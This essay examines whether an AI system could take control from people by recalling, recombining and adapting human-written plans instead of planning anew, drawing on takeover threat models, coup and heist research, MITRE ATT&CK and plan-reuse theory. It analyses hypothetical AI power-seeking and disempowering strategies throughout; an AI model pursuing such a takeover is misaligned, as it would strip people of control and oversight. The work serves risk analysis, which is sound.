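# Whether Imitating Human-Written Plans Removes the Need for Novel Planning by AI

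## What it would mean for copied plans to make new planning unnecessary

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how it is likely to continue. Companies train these models on enormous collections of human writing, which include many plans. Most are everyday plans such as recipes and itineraries, but others appear in histories of coups, accounts of thefts and computer break-ins, and novels in which machines take over. Researchers who worry about AI taking power from people have mostly assumed that a system would have to work out how to do so itself, by predicting the results of its actions. One possible reply is that people have already done this work and published it, so a system could get by on copying. A model's weakness at original planning is a real barrier only if this reply is wrong, and only for as long as the weakness lasts.

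### Where a model's plans come from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a model. The first big stage is pretraining. A language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the fragment that came next would have received a higher probability. This is repeated over billions or trillions of examples. Pretraining is a form of imitation learning, which means training a system to produce what a person would do or write without scoring the results in the world. For example, a model that correctly predicts the text of a cake recipe gets the same credit whether or not the recipe works.

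Such a model can produce plans because it learns to predict texts that contain them. After an introduction about how to move house in a week, a text usually gives steps in a workable order, so a model that predicts well has to produce similar steps. In the report's example, a user asks for a trip and the model generates an itinerary from what it has learned about geography, transport and food. Pretraining does not determine how the model does this. It might reproduce one person's itinerary almost whole, combine several, or compute something about trains and opening hours.

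After pretraining, developers train the model further, largely through reinforcement learning. They reward some outputs and penalise others, and the training procedure shifts the model's policy accordingly. A policy is the rule, learned or written, by which a system chooses an action in each situation. Sometimes the reward depends on what human raters prefer. Sometimes it depends on whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code works, so this stage can reward results, but only those the developer can check during training. Much of the recent progress has come from this stage and from letting models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers also connect models to web browsers, memory and other tools, and call the result an agent. An agent can turn a written plan into a series of actions without a person intervening.

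So the leading systems are not pure imitators. They could use any skill at prediction they have gained from reinforcement learning for a takeover, as for anything else. The claim about copied plans concerns what a system could do with little or none of that skill.

### Why a takeover seems to need prediction

Training by reward changes a policy only after the system has acted and the training procedure has scored the act. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with a trained system that itself searches through possible plans and picks one it predicts will do well. Such a system can adjust to a novel situation immediately, without waiting for the training procedure to correct it.

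The same reasoning applies to takeover. No developer trains a system by letting it repeatedly seize real countries and rewarding the successful attempts, though training might reward parts of a takeover, such as winning a war game. A system attempting a takeover would therefore have no rewarded habit to fall back on. According to the argument, it would have to plan by predicting consequences, which means working out what an action would lead to before taking it and using the answer to decide. This requires a world model, meaning information inside the system that allows it to predict the effects of actions.

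Hubinger and colleagues give a small formula for why search should win out in varied surroundings. Suppose there are N situations, each of which needs a completely distinct policy. The training procedure can spend P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Let x be the search that the trained system does for itself on the spot, and f(x) what it costs the training procedure to produce a system capable of that. The training procedure has to spread whatever remains over all N situations, so each one gets

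$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits in total. One more bit of on-the-spot search helps every situation by a full bit, and takes away only a share of the tuning, one Nth of its cost. If the extra bit costs 50 bits of training, it pays once there are more than 50 distinct situations. The authors call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and one of those assumptions, "completely distinct", turns out to matter a good deal here.

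Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worries about systems that seek power because it would help them with their other objectives. His reasoning applies only to systems that do what he calls agentic planning: they have objectives, use a model of the world to work out plans that would serve those objectives, and then carry the plans out. His standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Merely writing out a plan doesn't qualify. In his example of a text predictor like GPT-3 continuing a line that introduces an excellent business plan, the system is not planning in his sense unless it selects its output to promote its objectives, however good the business plan is.

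Other takeover arguments start by assuming that AI can make novel plans. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* assumes that training produces a "generally competent creative planner" that can tackle novel problems. *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024) considers systems doing science on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which would have to overcome many novel obstacles and would, it argues, act much like something that picks actions for their outcomes. In the discussion of *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, a parent mentions a ten-year-old who is pursuing a thirty-year career plan, which he can't have learned from a thirty-year history of rewards. But that remark concerns a kind of AI that nobody has invented yet, and the other two works also describe future systems. All three illustrate what a planner could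 do without establishing that only a planner could do it.

### Letting other people do the predicting

The reply attacks the argument's step from "no rewarded habit" to "it must predict". Pretraining gives a language model plenty of behaviour that nobody ever rewarded. If a conspirator once thought hard about what would follow from each step of a plot, and later wrote a memoir, then the conspirator has already done the predicting.

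Hubinger and colleagues point out, for a different purpose, that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does no searching, since the search was done by the person who designed it. On the view under discussion, a written plan is rather like a bottle cap. A template is a plan, or part of one, that a person wrote down and a system can recall and reuse. Recombination joins pieces of several templates into a sequence that none of them contains. Adaptation changes a template so that it works in a situation its author did not describe. Together, templates, recombination and adaptation are supposed to make novel planning unnecessary. Novel planning means building or changing a course of action by consequence prediction where no template already fits.

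If the reply is right, the situations are not completely distinct. If what look like 500 situations are variations on 20, then N in the formula is 20, and on-the-spot search that uses 50 bits per bit is no longer worthwhile. The formula also leaves out the search that human authors have already done. The number of distinct situations is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between cookery and seizing power.

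The closest thing to this reply in print is a passing suggestion in *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay, that a future assistant might be a sort of simulator which selects from a set of "human-like" plans. The essay uses this suggestion to argue that a capable assistant need not carry one lasting goal from task to task. It doesn't claim that copying is enough, and it predicts that future systems will get round obstacles and be capable of some form of planning. It also gives a good example of how copying can fail. A rat has learned to walk three steps forward and press a lever, and an experimenter moves the rat back so that the lever is six steps away. The rat will walk three steps and paw the air if it is repeating its routine, but will walk all six if it is trying to reach the lever.

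The claim is that a system could carry out a disempowering strategy, a course of action that takes lasting control away from people, by recalling, recombining and adapting templates, without novel planning. It must be clear whether "people" means the citizens of one state or all humanity, because states have fallen to coups many times, but there is no true account of taking control from humanity, since it hasn't happened.

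### Four jobs, and three things the claim could mean

Foresight does several jobs in a plan, and a template relieves its user of some of them more than others.

People usually think of planning as composing, which means deciding which steps to take and in what order. A template already contains that work. Planning also involves choosing among plans. An author may recommend a plan, but did not compare it with the alternatives for a reader in another decade and country. A model could choose the plan whose circumstances most resemble the present ones, but it would be choosing without comparing the plans' consequences. Fitting a plan means replacing the author's people, places and times with those at hand, but the author's predictions were about the original ones. Finally, plans fail partway and need repair, and a template covers only the failures its author thought of.

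The reply is most convincing about composing. A model's ability to write fluent plans on request is some evidence about that job, but little evidence about the other three.

The claim also has three readings, which differ greatly in strength. On the no-prediction reading, the system never predicts consequences, because another template covers the case whenever it has to choose, fit or repair. On the local-prediction reading, it follows templates where they fit, predicts only where they don't, and then returns to the template. On the familiar-means reading, the system can plan in full, with prediction in all four jobs, but every step is of a kind somebody has used before. The claim then no longer conflicts with Hubinger and Carlsmith, since such a system is a planner by anyone's standard. It may still interest someone who has to guard against known methods.

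Carlsmith counts a system as a planner, whatever its internal machinery, if what it does is close enough to planning to justify the same predictions about its behaviour. An imitator with a template for every contingency might meet that definition. It would not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, which requires an actual search inside the system. The no-prediction reading is therefore a claim about what happens inside the system, and good behaviour alone can't prove it.

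### A closed bridge

Suppose a guidebook's directions from a railway station to a museum are to leave by the north door, cross the footbridge, follow the canal to the lock and turn left, but the footbridge is closed today.

If the guidebook says that walkers can use the road bridge when the footbridge is shut, a traveller can follow that instruction as mechanically as the rest. The traveller doesn't need to predict anything, because the author already foresaw the closure. A diversion sign would work too, because whoever put it up did the predicting. The traveller might also have learned from other guidebooks to take the next bridge along. That habit is also a template and will mostly work, but a traveller who relies on it won't discover until arriving that the next bridge is only for trains. In these cases, the claim can be true even on the no-prediction reading.

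Without the line in the book, the sign or the habit, the traveller opens a map, finds a road bridge to the east, works out that crossing it leads back to the canal before the lock, and goes that way. The no-prediction reading is false for this trip. The local-prediction reading still holds, because the traveller made only one prediction, about one stretch of the walk, and the book supplied the rest of the route.

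Now suppose the museum admits nobody after four and the detour takes forty minutes. The traveller may do better to catch a bus, or to see the market today and the museum tomorrow, and either choice changes what else is possible that afternoon. The traveller therefore has to plan the day again rather than patch a single gap. Only the familiar-means reading still holds, because every leg is a walk or a bus ride of the sort any guidebook describes. The bridge is closed in every version, but the versions differ in what the guidebook already covers and in how much of the rest of the plan the closure affects.

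Judging whether copied plans could replace new planning in a takeover starts with the written record, and with what accounts of coups, heists and hacking leave undecided for anyone who reuses them. The next questions are how those gaps get filled and whether filling them always requires prediction, which some theorems about world models address. A large stock of examples might leave few gaps, so it also matters how far a system can extend that stock by recombining examples. Claims about a particular model need a test, such as an obfuscation test, in which an experimenter replaces every meaningful name in a familiar problem so that the model can't solve it by recalling the wording. Trial and correction might partly replace foresight, at least where failures do little harm. Stories of machine takeover need separate treatment because they are the part of the record in which all humanity loses.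 The last question is what a takeover would require of a system besides a plan.

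## What written plans for coups, heists and hacking leave open

A short bread recipe might have four steps: mix flour, water, salt and yeast; knead until smooth; leave the dough somewhere warm until it has doubled; and bake for 35 minutes. The reader still has to work out a good deal, even though the recipe looks like a complete plan.

The author assumed a working oven and wheat flour without stating these preconditions, so a reader who has only rice flour could follow every step and end up with a dense loaf. "Somewhere warm" is a blank that readers fill in with a place in their own kitchens. The timing is partly open, since the dough is ready whenever it has doubled, and the 35 minutes that suited the author's oven may be wrong for another. The author doesn't say what to do if the dough still hasn't risen after three hours. "Until smooth" relies on a feel for dough that the author has and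 perhaps couldn't put into words.

These gaps affect different parts of planning. A reader who misses a precondition has chosen the wrong plan. Filling in blanks and adjusting times are part of fitting a plan to the situation, and dough that won't rise means the plan needs repair. The feel for dough is a physical skill rather than part of planning, because someone could foresee exactly what good kneading would achieve and still be unable to do it.

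Some gaps are also much easier to notice than others. The phrase "somewhere warm" plainly needs filling in, but nothing in the text points to an unstated precondition. A system that recalls the recipe because somebody asked for bread has no cue to check that there is flour.

### A handbook, a casebook and a catalogue

Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (2016) is the nearest thing to a recipe for a coup. It revises a handbook that Edward Luttwak, a military strategist, first published in 1968. The publisher describes the original as step-by-step instructions. Luttwak is unusual in spelling out his preconditions, which are that only a small part of the population has a say in politics, foreign powers don't have too much influence, and the state has a political centre. David Frum, quoted by Political Wire in *Coup d'État* (2020), thinks the book makes an important point in showing that coups are almost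 impossible in highly advanced societies. But the revised edition also considers how prolonged economic distress can make stable democracies vulnerable. So even the preconditions, which seem the most durable part of the book, may change over fifty years.

A general handbook can't identify the people a plot needs. Luttwak can explain that a plot depends on who would join it, but the answer differs in every country and changes with every round of promotions. His methods also become outdated. A reviewer of the new edition notes that plotters in the age of the internet could no longer control the news through one central television station, though in 1968 the idea that they could would hardly have seemed like an assumption.

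The best-known collection of heists is a casebook for defenders. Lafleur, Purvis and colleagues (2015) wrote *The Perfect Heist* to find lessons for guarding nuclear materials. Attacks on those materials are too rare to study, so they examined 23 large robberies and attempted robberies, using books, news reports and documentaries to fill in up to 155 fields of information on each case. Despite the word "recipes" in the subtitle, the cases are histories, each describing the route one group took on one occasion. Such histories usually omit the routes the group considered and rejected, and they don't separate the facts that mattered from those that were incidental.

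The public record also has the least detail on what an imitator would most need to know. Lafleur and colleagues could estimate planning time for only 15 of the 23 cases. Clopés and Balcells (2025), in *The Science of Art Theft*, set out to build a similar database of 40 museum thefts but had to drop two of the original seven categories, one on planning and resources and one on failures and mistakes, because they couldn't find enough information. The information was missing partly because the police never caught some of the thieves and others refused to explain how they had planned. A model trained on everything in print about museum thefts would therefore learn a lot about what thieves did, but much less about how they chose to do it or how they responded when something went wrong.

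MITRE, an American non-profit, publishes a catalogue of computer intrusion methods called ATT&CK. It sorts the known behaviour of intruders by aim and method, with reported examples and advice on detection. Security teams use it as a common vocabulary. It isn't a plan, because MITRE doesn't put the methods into a sequence that an intruder would follow. Two intrusions could consist of the same entries and have little else in common.

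| What the reader must supply | Luttwak | Lafleur and colleagues | MITRE's ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Stated for whole states, but open to revision | Buried in each story | Partly stated, as the kinds of system a method applies to |
| Blanks | The people and institutions of one country | Almost everything about a different target | The victim's network and defences |
| Order and timing | A general sequence without dates | One sequence, recorded afterwards | No fixed sequence |
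| Response to failure | General warnings | A few improvised recoveries | Mostly advice for the defender |
| Unwritten skill | Judging whom to trust | The trades and experience of the team | Experience with software and networks |

A system could not simply follow any of these three as a template. Luttwak's handbook goes furthest in combining steps into a plan, and ATT&CK does this least. With all three, the reader must still do nearly all the work of adapting the steps to the situation and fixing the plan when steps fail.

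### Why more detail doesn't finish a plan

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued that a longer handbook wouldn't solve this. Her book *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) is about a photocopier with a computerised help system. The designers had given the system plans for various copying jobs. It displayed instructions one at a time and used the machine's state to track the users' progress. Suchman filmed pairs of beginners trying to use it, then set out in separate columns what they did and which of those actions the machine could detect.

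The machine could detect little beyond button presses and paper. It could not see the users' faces or hear them wondering aloud what an instruction meant. Sometimes they made a mistake that the machine happened to register as the correct action. It then went on to the next instruction, and the mistake surfaced only later, when neither the users nor the machine could easily trace it.

Suchman concluded that plans in general are a resource for action and don't determine its course. In her example, someone about to canoe down a stretch of rapids sensibly stops above them to plan a route between the rocks. Once in the rapids, the canoeist responds to each current as it comes and relies on skill. The plan was still useful if it put the canoeist in a good position to use that skill.

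Clarifying an instruction helps, but each clarification leaves something else for the reader to judge. If the baker asks what "smooth" means, the author can answer that the dough should spring back under a finger, but the baker then has to judge how hard to press and how quickly it should spring back.

Philip Agre and David Chapman, AI researchers from MIT, contrast two views of plans in *What Are Plans For?* (1990). In the first, a plan is a program, which an agent carries out as a computer runs code, without needing to understand it. The plan's author must then have anticipated everything relevant, including what other people will do. In the second, a plan is a form of communication, like street directions from a friend. "Take the first right" is useful only to someone who can tell a street from a driveway and who will notice if the first right is a building site. The user has to work out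 what the words mean in that setting, and could get about sensibly without any directions.

The claim that copying is enough seems most plausible if plans are programs, because then the text contains everything needed to carry them out. If plans are communication, they also need a competent reader. A language model has trained on thousands of recipes and a great deal of other writing about kitchens, so it will often work out what a recipe means by "somewhere warm" as well as a person would. But it can't learn the current state of a particular kitchen from old text.

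Neither work shows that the reader has to fill the gaps by predicting consequences. Agre and Chapman had earlier built Pengi, a program that played a video game about a penguin with no plan and no lookahead, by responding to whatever was near the penguin at that moment. Their alternative to following a program was improvisation. This gives some support to the case for copying, although a player can lose a video game and start again, which is often impossible after a failed coup or heist.

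Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon objected, in *Situated Action: A Symbolic Interpretation* (1993), that a conventional program can respond to its surroundings if it has the right perceptions and rules. I think this weakens the copier example, because a machine with a camera would have caught some of the users' mistakes. It weakens the point about the regress less, because the system still has to get the rules from somewhere, such as the text, other texts, or its own reasoning.

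### What builders couldn't learn from papers

Skill seems the hardest gap for copying to fill, because nobody may have written it down. For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed scientists who had tried to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. He found nobody who had succeeded using published articles alone. Everyone with a working laser had been in touch with people who already had one, usually through visits and telephone calls, though such contact didn't guarantee success.

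Secrecy was part of the reason, but the scientists who had working lasers also didn't always know which features made them work. For example, the length of one electrical connection turned out to be important, but neither the builders who happened to have made it short nor those who had made it long had any reason to bring it up.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins's later study of measurements of sapphire crystals, distinguishes several reasons why knowledge goes unwritten. Experts may hide what they know, fail to realise that a reader needs it, or do something without ever noticing that they do it. Other knowledge has to be shown in person, and some may be impossible for anyone to state. These differences matter for a language model because something an expert merely didn't think to mention can be written down as soon as someone asks, and future models can train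 on it. Only knowledge that nobody can state is permanently out of reach of text, and it is hard to say how much of it there is.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a bolder argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), based on interviews with American weapons designers and the histories of several national programmes. They concluded that weapons design depends so much on experienced people that some of the knowledge could be lost if one generation retired without training the next. Britain, for example, took longer to build its first bomb than Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first ones, even though British scientists had worked there. Los Alamos opened in 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945, while Britain decided to build its own in January 1947 and didn't test one until October 1952.

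A programme also needs factories and money, though, and a shortage of either would cause delay whatever the designers knew, which weakens that comparison. There is also contrary evidence from the 1960s, when an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of weapons to produce a design from public sources, and judged the result credible. Nobody built it, so the exercise is little evidence about the skill of making things. The physicists also did novel planning, because they calculated what would happen instead of copying a template.

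Collins's laser builders were trained scientists with workshops, whereas a language model would depend on people or machines for anything physical. A heist needs people who can do physical work, and a coup needs somebody whom soldiers trust. Hacking consists largely of typing, and people who work with computers often publish the commands and code they use. Missing skill is therefore less of an obstacle to hacking than to a heist or a coup, although the model may still lack experience of how a particular network behaves.

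### How coups have gone

No data set records which plotters followed a template, so nobody can compare the success rates of copied and original coups. Researchers can, however, count how often coups succeed overall.

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) counted illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other members of a state's elite to remove its leader. They called an attempt successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days, so the 1991 attempt that displaced Mikhail Gorbachev for three days counts as a failure. Of 457 attempts in 94 states, 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Powell and Thyne still maintain the list. They added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions, so the totals may change.

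The success rate of about half covers only coups that reached an open attempt. Powell and Thyne leave out earlier plots because the evidence for them is poor and governments sometimes invent them. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which uses its own definitions and covers 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them, and even the lower figure omits plots that nobody discovered or that the plotters quietly gave up. Someone starting from a handbook has not yet reached an open attempt, so the lower figure is more relevant, though it is probably still too high.

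Every coup adds to the stock of examples, so if plotters had learned more from the written record than rulers did, success should have become more common. Powell and Thyne found no steady rise. The success rate peaked around 1970 and again around 1980, then declined until the turn of the century. It rose again from 2003, and 12 of the 18 attempts between then and the end of 2010 succeeded. The trend doesn't prove that examples are useless, because the mix of countries and plotters also changed over those sixty years, but one would expect a different trend if the additional examples were making coups easier.

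Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) treats a coup as a problem of coordination within the army. Singh interviewed people who had taken part in coups in Ghana and analysed attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000. He argues that most officers want to end up on the winning side and don't want to fight their colleagues, so each tries to do what he expects the others to do, and the outcome depends on those expectations. In Singh's data, attempts led by the most senior commanders succeeded about two-thirds of the time, and those from the lowest ranks less than a third of the time. A junior soldier who copied a general's plan perfectly would still lack the general's influence over what everyone else expects.

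Following a familiar template can have an advantage, however, because people find it easier to coordinate when they recognise what is going on. If every officer knows how coups usually unfold, a familiar opening may lead them to expect the coup to succeed, so a well-known plan might work partly because it is well known. But the same officers also know how other coups collapsed, and a written plan can't determine which ones they will think of.

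### Do coups spread by example?

If seeing a coup made it much easier to carry one out, coups should spread. Richard Li and William Thompson tested this in *The "Coup Contagion" Hypothesis* (1975) by checking whether the coups of 1946 to 1970 were scattered over time as independent events would be. They concluded that the coups were not independent, and took this as support for contagion.

Coups can bunch together even when no plotters copy one another. Suppose three neighbouring countries depend on cocoa exports and the price collapses. All three governments may face coups that year even if none of the plotters knows about the others. Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018), in *Are Coups Really Contagious?*, argue that earlier studies couldn't separate this from real influence. They used extreme bounds analysis, running the same test under many combinations of reasonable assumptions and examining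 the whole spread of results. They varied the assumed speed of influence and the other causes they allowed for, and also tested routes such as trade. The results from nearly 1.2 million models "clearly undercut coup contagion". Events that depend on mass participation, by contrast, did spread reliably across borders.

I find the later study more convincing because it addresses the alternative explanation directly, but it doesn't show that plotters never copy. Someone might imitate a coup from another continent twenty years earlier, which wouldn't appear as contagion between neighbours. Or examples may already be so plentiful that one more adds nothing. The second possibility seems likely to me, and it would mean that plotters rarely lack a plan to copy, but do lack the conditions that the plan assumes.

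John Londregan and Keith Poole found in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990) that a country that has had a coup is more likely to have another. Later plotters could be copying earlier ones, which would be relatively easy because the army and the capital are the same, so they would have less of the plan to work out themselves. It could equally be that whatever made the country unstable the first time is still there.

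### The heists people remember

In the Sandia sample, 18 of the 23 heists succeeded, but this 78% is not a reliable estimate of how often heists succeed in general. Lafleur and colleagues mostly chose robberies that appear repeatedly in seven lists of the most notorious heists. None of the five failures appears on any of those lists; the researchers added them deliberately to learn from them.

A language model is trained on far more text about heists that worked than about similar plans that didn't, so it has little basis for telling which features made the difference. People have written books and made films about the Antwerp diamond theft of 2003, for example, but a gang that gave up before breaking in would get a paragraph at most.

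How common insiders appear to be in heists depends on which cases are chosen. The Sandia sample has six heists with a known or suspected insider for every one without. An earlier RAND Corporation study, described by Lafleur and colleagues, covered 121 mostly smaller crimes and found a ratio of only 1.13 to one. Insiders weren't the norm among the museum thefts that Clopés and Balcells collected. Someone who read only about famous cases would conclude that a big theft needs help from inside.

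At least 13 of the 23 heists ran into unplanned events with significant effects, and the thieves overcame them in all but the five failures. In one case, a frightened employee couldn't remember a combination that had recently changed. In another, a gang leader radioed his helpers and got no answer because they had tuned to the wrong channel, so he had to go outside and find them. The thieves cut a third robbery short because a storm threatened to flood their way out.

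Going outside to look for someone takes little foresight. Most people would do it from habit, so a general template could probably cover this sort of repair. Deciding to leave early because of a storm is harder. The thieves had to weigh what they might still gain against the danger of being trapped, which depended on how fast the water would rise. The accounts are too brief to show how much thought went into either decision, but they do show that repair was a normal part of these crimes. A system that could only repeat a written sequence would have got stuck in many of them.

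The thieves also spent a long time fitting their plans to the target. The median planning time was about 17 weeks, and four of the heists took more than 100 weeks to plan. Most of the heists for which there was information involved at least one practice or reconnaissance visit. Sandia National Laboratories, in *Sandia report draws lessons learned from ‘perfect heists’ for national security*, counted some form of deception in 21 of the 23. Deception has to be fitted to the target especially closely, since it depends on what particular people expect to see. These findings don't show how much of the preparation was prediction and how much was observation.

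### Defenders can read too

Unlike a bread recipe, a plan for a heist or coup can also stop working once it is published, because guards and governments can read it and change their behaviour. Lafleur and colleagues observe that a heist plan usually works only once, because even a failed attempt reveals the weakness it relied on. Luttwak's publisher says his 1968 handbook on coups inspired precautions against them around the world.

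Political scientists call such precautions coup-proofing. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes them in Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia. Rulers there gave important posts to people bound to them by family or community, kept armed forces separate from the regular army, and had several security agencies watch one another. Each measure undermines an assumption that a coup template might contain, such as that whoever controls the army controls all the armed men in the capital. The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* notes that purges are also a known consequence of failed coups, so a second group of plotters may face an army with different officers.

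Erica De Bruin tested one of these measures in *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018). She found that coups were more likely to fail where the ruler had armed forces outside the regular military. But such forces didn't make attempts rarer, and attempts became more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force, presumably because the army resented its rival.

That is one reason why defences lag behind what everyone knows, and a lack of money is another. Two years before thieves robbed the Gardner Museum in Boston in 1990, an independent evaluation had recommended specific improvements, and the head of security had asked for funds to hire better-qualified guards. The museum was in financial trouble and never found the money. In Antwerp, the managers of the diamond centre wouldn't allow an insurance evaluation, possibly because they already knew of several weaknesses. Computer defences can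 lag even when a repair is free. The WannaCry outbreak of May 2017 spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier.

A published plan can still work. Roughly half of open coup attempts succeeded over six decades, and rulers could buy Luttwak's book for most of that time. But publication adds another unstated precondition to every template, which is that the defenders haven't yet acted on it. A system can't tell from the text whether they fixed the weakness the next day or left it alone for thirty years, so it has to examine the target as it is now.

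## How much work it takes to adapt an old plan

When an old plan doesn't quite fit the present situation, a system can either change it or start again. Copying saves planning only if changing the plan is less work. Researchers in classical planning, the branch of AI that writes planning problems in a precise format, have studied this since the 1980s. They found that reusing an old plan often saves effort but isn't guaranteed to, and that requiring the new plan to stay close to the old one can create more work.

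Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, use a standard version of the format. A planning problem consists of a list of facts that can each be true or false, a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. The goal lists facts that must be true at the end, and may also list some that must be false. Each action has preconditions, which have to hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. If S is the current state and the action's preconditions hold, the next state is

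$$(S \cup \text{facts made true}) \setminus \text{facts made false}$$

A plan is a sequence of actions, and it solves the problem if it turns the starting state into one that meets the goal. The plan fails if any action's preconditions don't hold when that action is due.

In this format, somebody has already written down every relevant fact and every effect, so it suits the view of plans as programs that Agre and Chapman criticised. Plans for coups and heists leave a lot unwritten, so anyone adapting one has to fill those gaps as well as deal with any difficulty that remains in the formal version.

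### A delivery and a locked door

Suppose a courier has to get a parcel from a depot into an office, and these are the available actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the parcel | Courier at depot, parcel at depot | Parcel in van | Parcel at depot |
| Take the key | Courier at depot, key at depot | Courier has key | Key at depot |
| Drive to the office | Courier at depot | Courier at office | Courier at depot |
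| Unlock the door | Courier at office, courier has key | Door unlocked | Nothing |
| Carry the parcel in | Courier at office, parcel in van, door unlocked | Parcel inside | Parcel in van |

The stored plan has three steps: load the parcel, drive to the office, and carry the parcel in. Somebody wrote it when the office door was unlocked. Today the door is locked, but everything else is the same.

The courier can repair the plan by going through it on paper. Loading and driving both work, but carrying the parcel in requires an unlocked door. Only one action unlocks the door, so it has to go just before the last step. That action requires the courier to be at the office, which is true by then, and to have the key, which isn't. Only one action supplies the key, and it requires the courier to be at the depot. Driving takes the courier away from the depot, so the courier has to take the key before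 setting off. The repaired plan is to load the parcel, take the key, drive, unlock the door and carry the parcel in. A final check confirms that every precondition now holds and that the new steps haven't undone anything.

One changed fact required two new steps in different parts of the plan. The old plan would have failed at the door, but one of the new steps belonged at the depot. This repair was easy because only one action could meet each unmet precondition. If there were ten ways to get through the door, and ten ways to meet the preconditions of each, the courier would already have a hundred combinations to consider.

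### A program that adapted recipes

CHEF, the best-known early program for reusing plans, invented Szechwan recipes. Hammond described it in his Yale doctoral thesis, *Case-based Planning* (1986), and published a book on the same approach in 1989. He saw planning as mostly remembering. For example, a surgeon preparing for an operation recalls similar operations and adjusts what worked, rather than building a new procedure from elementary movements.

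When a user asked for a stir-fry with beef and broccoli, CHEF searched its memory for a recipe that met as many of those goals as possible. It retrieved beef with green beans and replaced the beans with broccoli. It then ran the new recipe through a simulator. For each kind of step, the simulator had precondition rules, which determined whether the step could happen, and result rules, which determined how it would change the taste, texture and size of the ingredients. Under the result rules, meat gives off liquid when stir-fried, and crisp vegetables go soggy when stir-fried in liquid, so the simulated broccoli came out soggy. CHEF detected this problem by comparing the simulator's results with its goals.

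CHEF next traced the failure back through the steps to find its cause, which determined the possible repairs. If the cause was an unwanted side effect, CHEF could try to remove it, but if it was something the recipe needed, CHEF had to find a repair that left it in place. For example, when CHEF added strawberries to a vanilla soufflé, the simulated soufflé collapsed because the fruit contained too much liquid. CHEF kept the strawberries and added more egg white.

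Finally, CHEF stored the repaired recipe under both the goals it met and the problem it avoided. A later request for chicken with snow peas matched the stored problem of soggy vegetables, so CHEF started from the beef and broccoli recipe, which already dealt with it. This is good evidence for copying, since one repair kept CHEF from repeating the mistake. But a stored repair can be wrong for the next dish. When CHEF had only the strawberry soufflé recipe to adapt for a chocolate soufflé, it kept the extra egg white and the result was dry.

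Repairs could also cause new failures. CHEF adapted its recipe for fish with peanuts from one in which rice wine hid the fish's taste of iodine. The peanuts needed salt, but the salt brought the iodine taste back. CHEF added more rice wine, but the extra liquid spoiled the fish's texture. It then replaced some of the wine with crushed ginger, which hid the taste without adding liquid.

CHEF produced 21 new recipes from ten starting ones. Hammond describes failed first versions of eight of the new recipes, but this isn't a fair estimate of how often adaptation fails, because he chose requests that would either cause problems or test what CHEF had learned from earlier ones. He also remarks that the recipes had "passed the test of a machine's hallucination of the world", meaning that they were tested in simulation and no one needed to cook them.

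So a program designed to show how much a planner can get from memory still contained a simulator. CHEF is weaker evidence than it seems that reuse always needs foresight, because the simulator took the place of cooking the dish, and a person with a kitchen could have found the soggy broccoli by eating it. Hammond also stresses that CHEF tried to anticipate trouble by recalling earlier failures instead of by simulating. But the first time CHEF met a problem, it had no earlier failure to recall, so it needed either a simulation or a real meal to discover the problem, and causal knowledge to work out what to change. Hammond notes in *Explaining and Repairing Plans That Fail* that the same repair method can fix a plan that someone finds to be faulty before running it.

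### No guaranteed saving

CHEF shows that reuse can work in one small domain, cooking. Nebel and Koehler asked whether reuse is guaranteed to save work in general, so they studied the worst case, which is the most computation that any problem of a given size could need. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if that amount grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. Planning in the format above is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method always solves such problems without the time growing exponentially. The number of steps in even the shortest plan can grow exponentially with the number of facts.

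Having an old plan to adapt doesn't move the planning problem into an easier complexity class. An empty plan also counts as an old plan, so a method that could efficiently adapt any old plan could also efficiently plan from nothing. This argument isn't very convincing on its own, because people who want to reuse plans expect to start from something useful. Nebel and Koehler therefore also considered the case where the old problem differs from the new one by a single fact in the goal.

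If planning in general takes a lot of computation, then adapting a plan to one extra goal fact must sometimes take a lot too, even if the planner can change as much of the old plan as it likes. Otherwise, a planner with 30 goal facts could start with an empty plan for an empty goal and add the facts one at a time, adapting the plan after each. It would have a plan for the whole goal after 30 adaptations that each took little computation, so planning itself would take little computation. This argument doesn't show which small changes require a lot of computation or how common they are.

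Keeping as much of an old plan as possible can be strictly harder than planning from scratch. Nebel and Koehler, who call this conservative modification, prove it by assuming, as most computer scientists do, that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution. Many people's instinct is to modify plans this way, because they assume they needn't think about the steps they keep. The proof uses logical formulas, but a planning problem in a kitchen can have the same structure.

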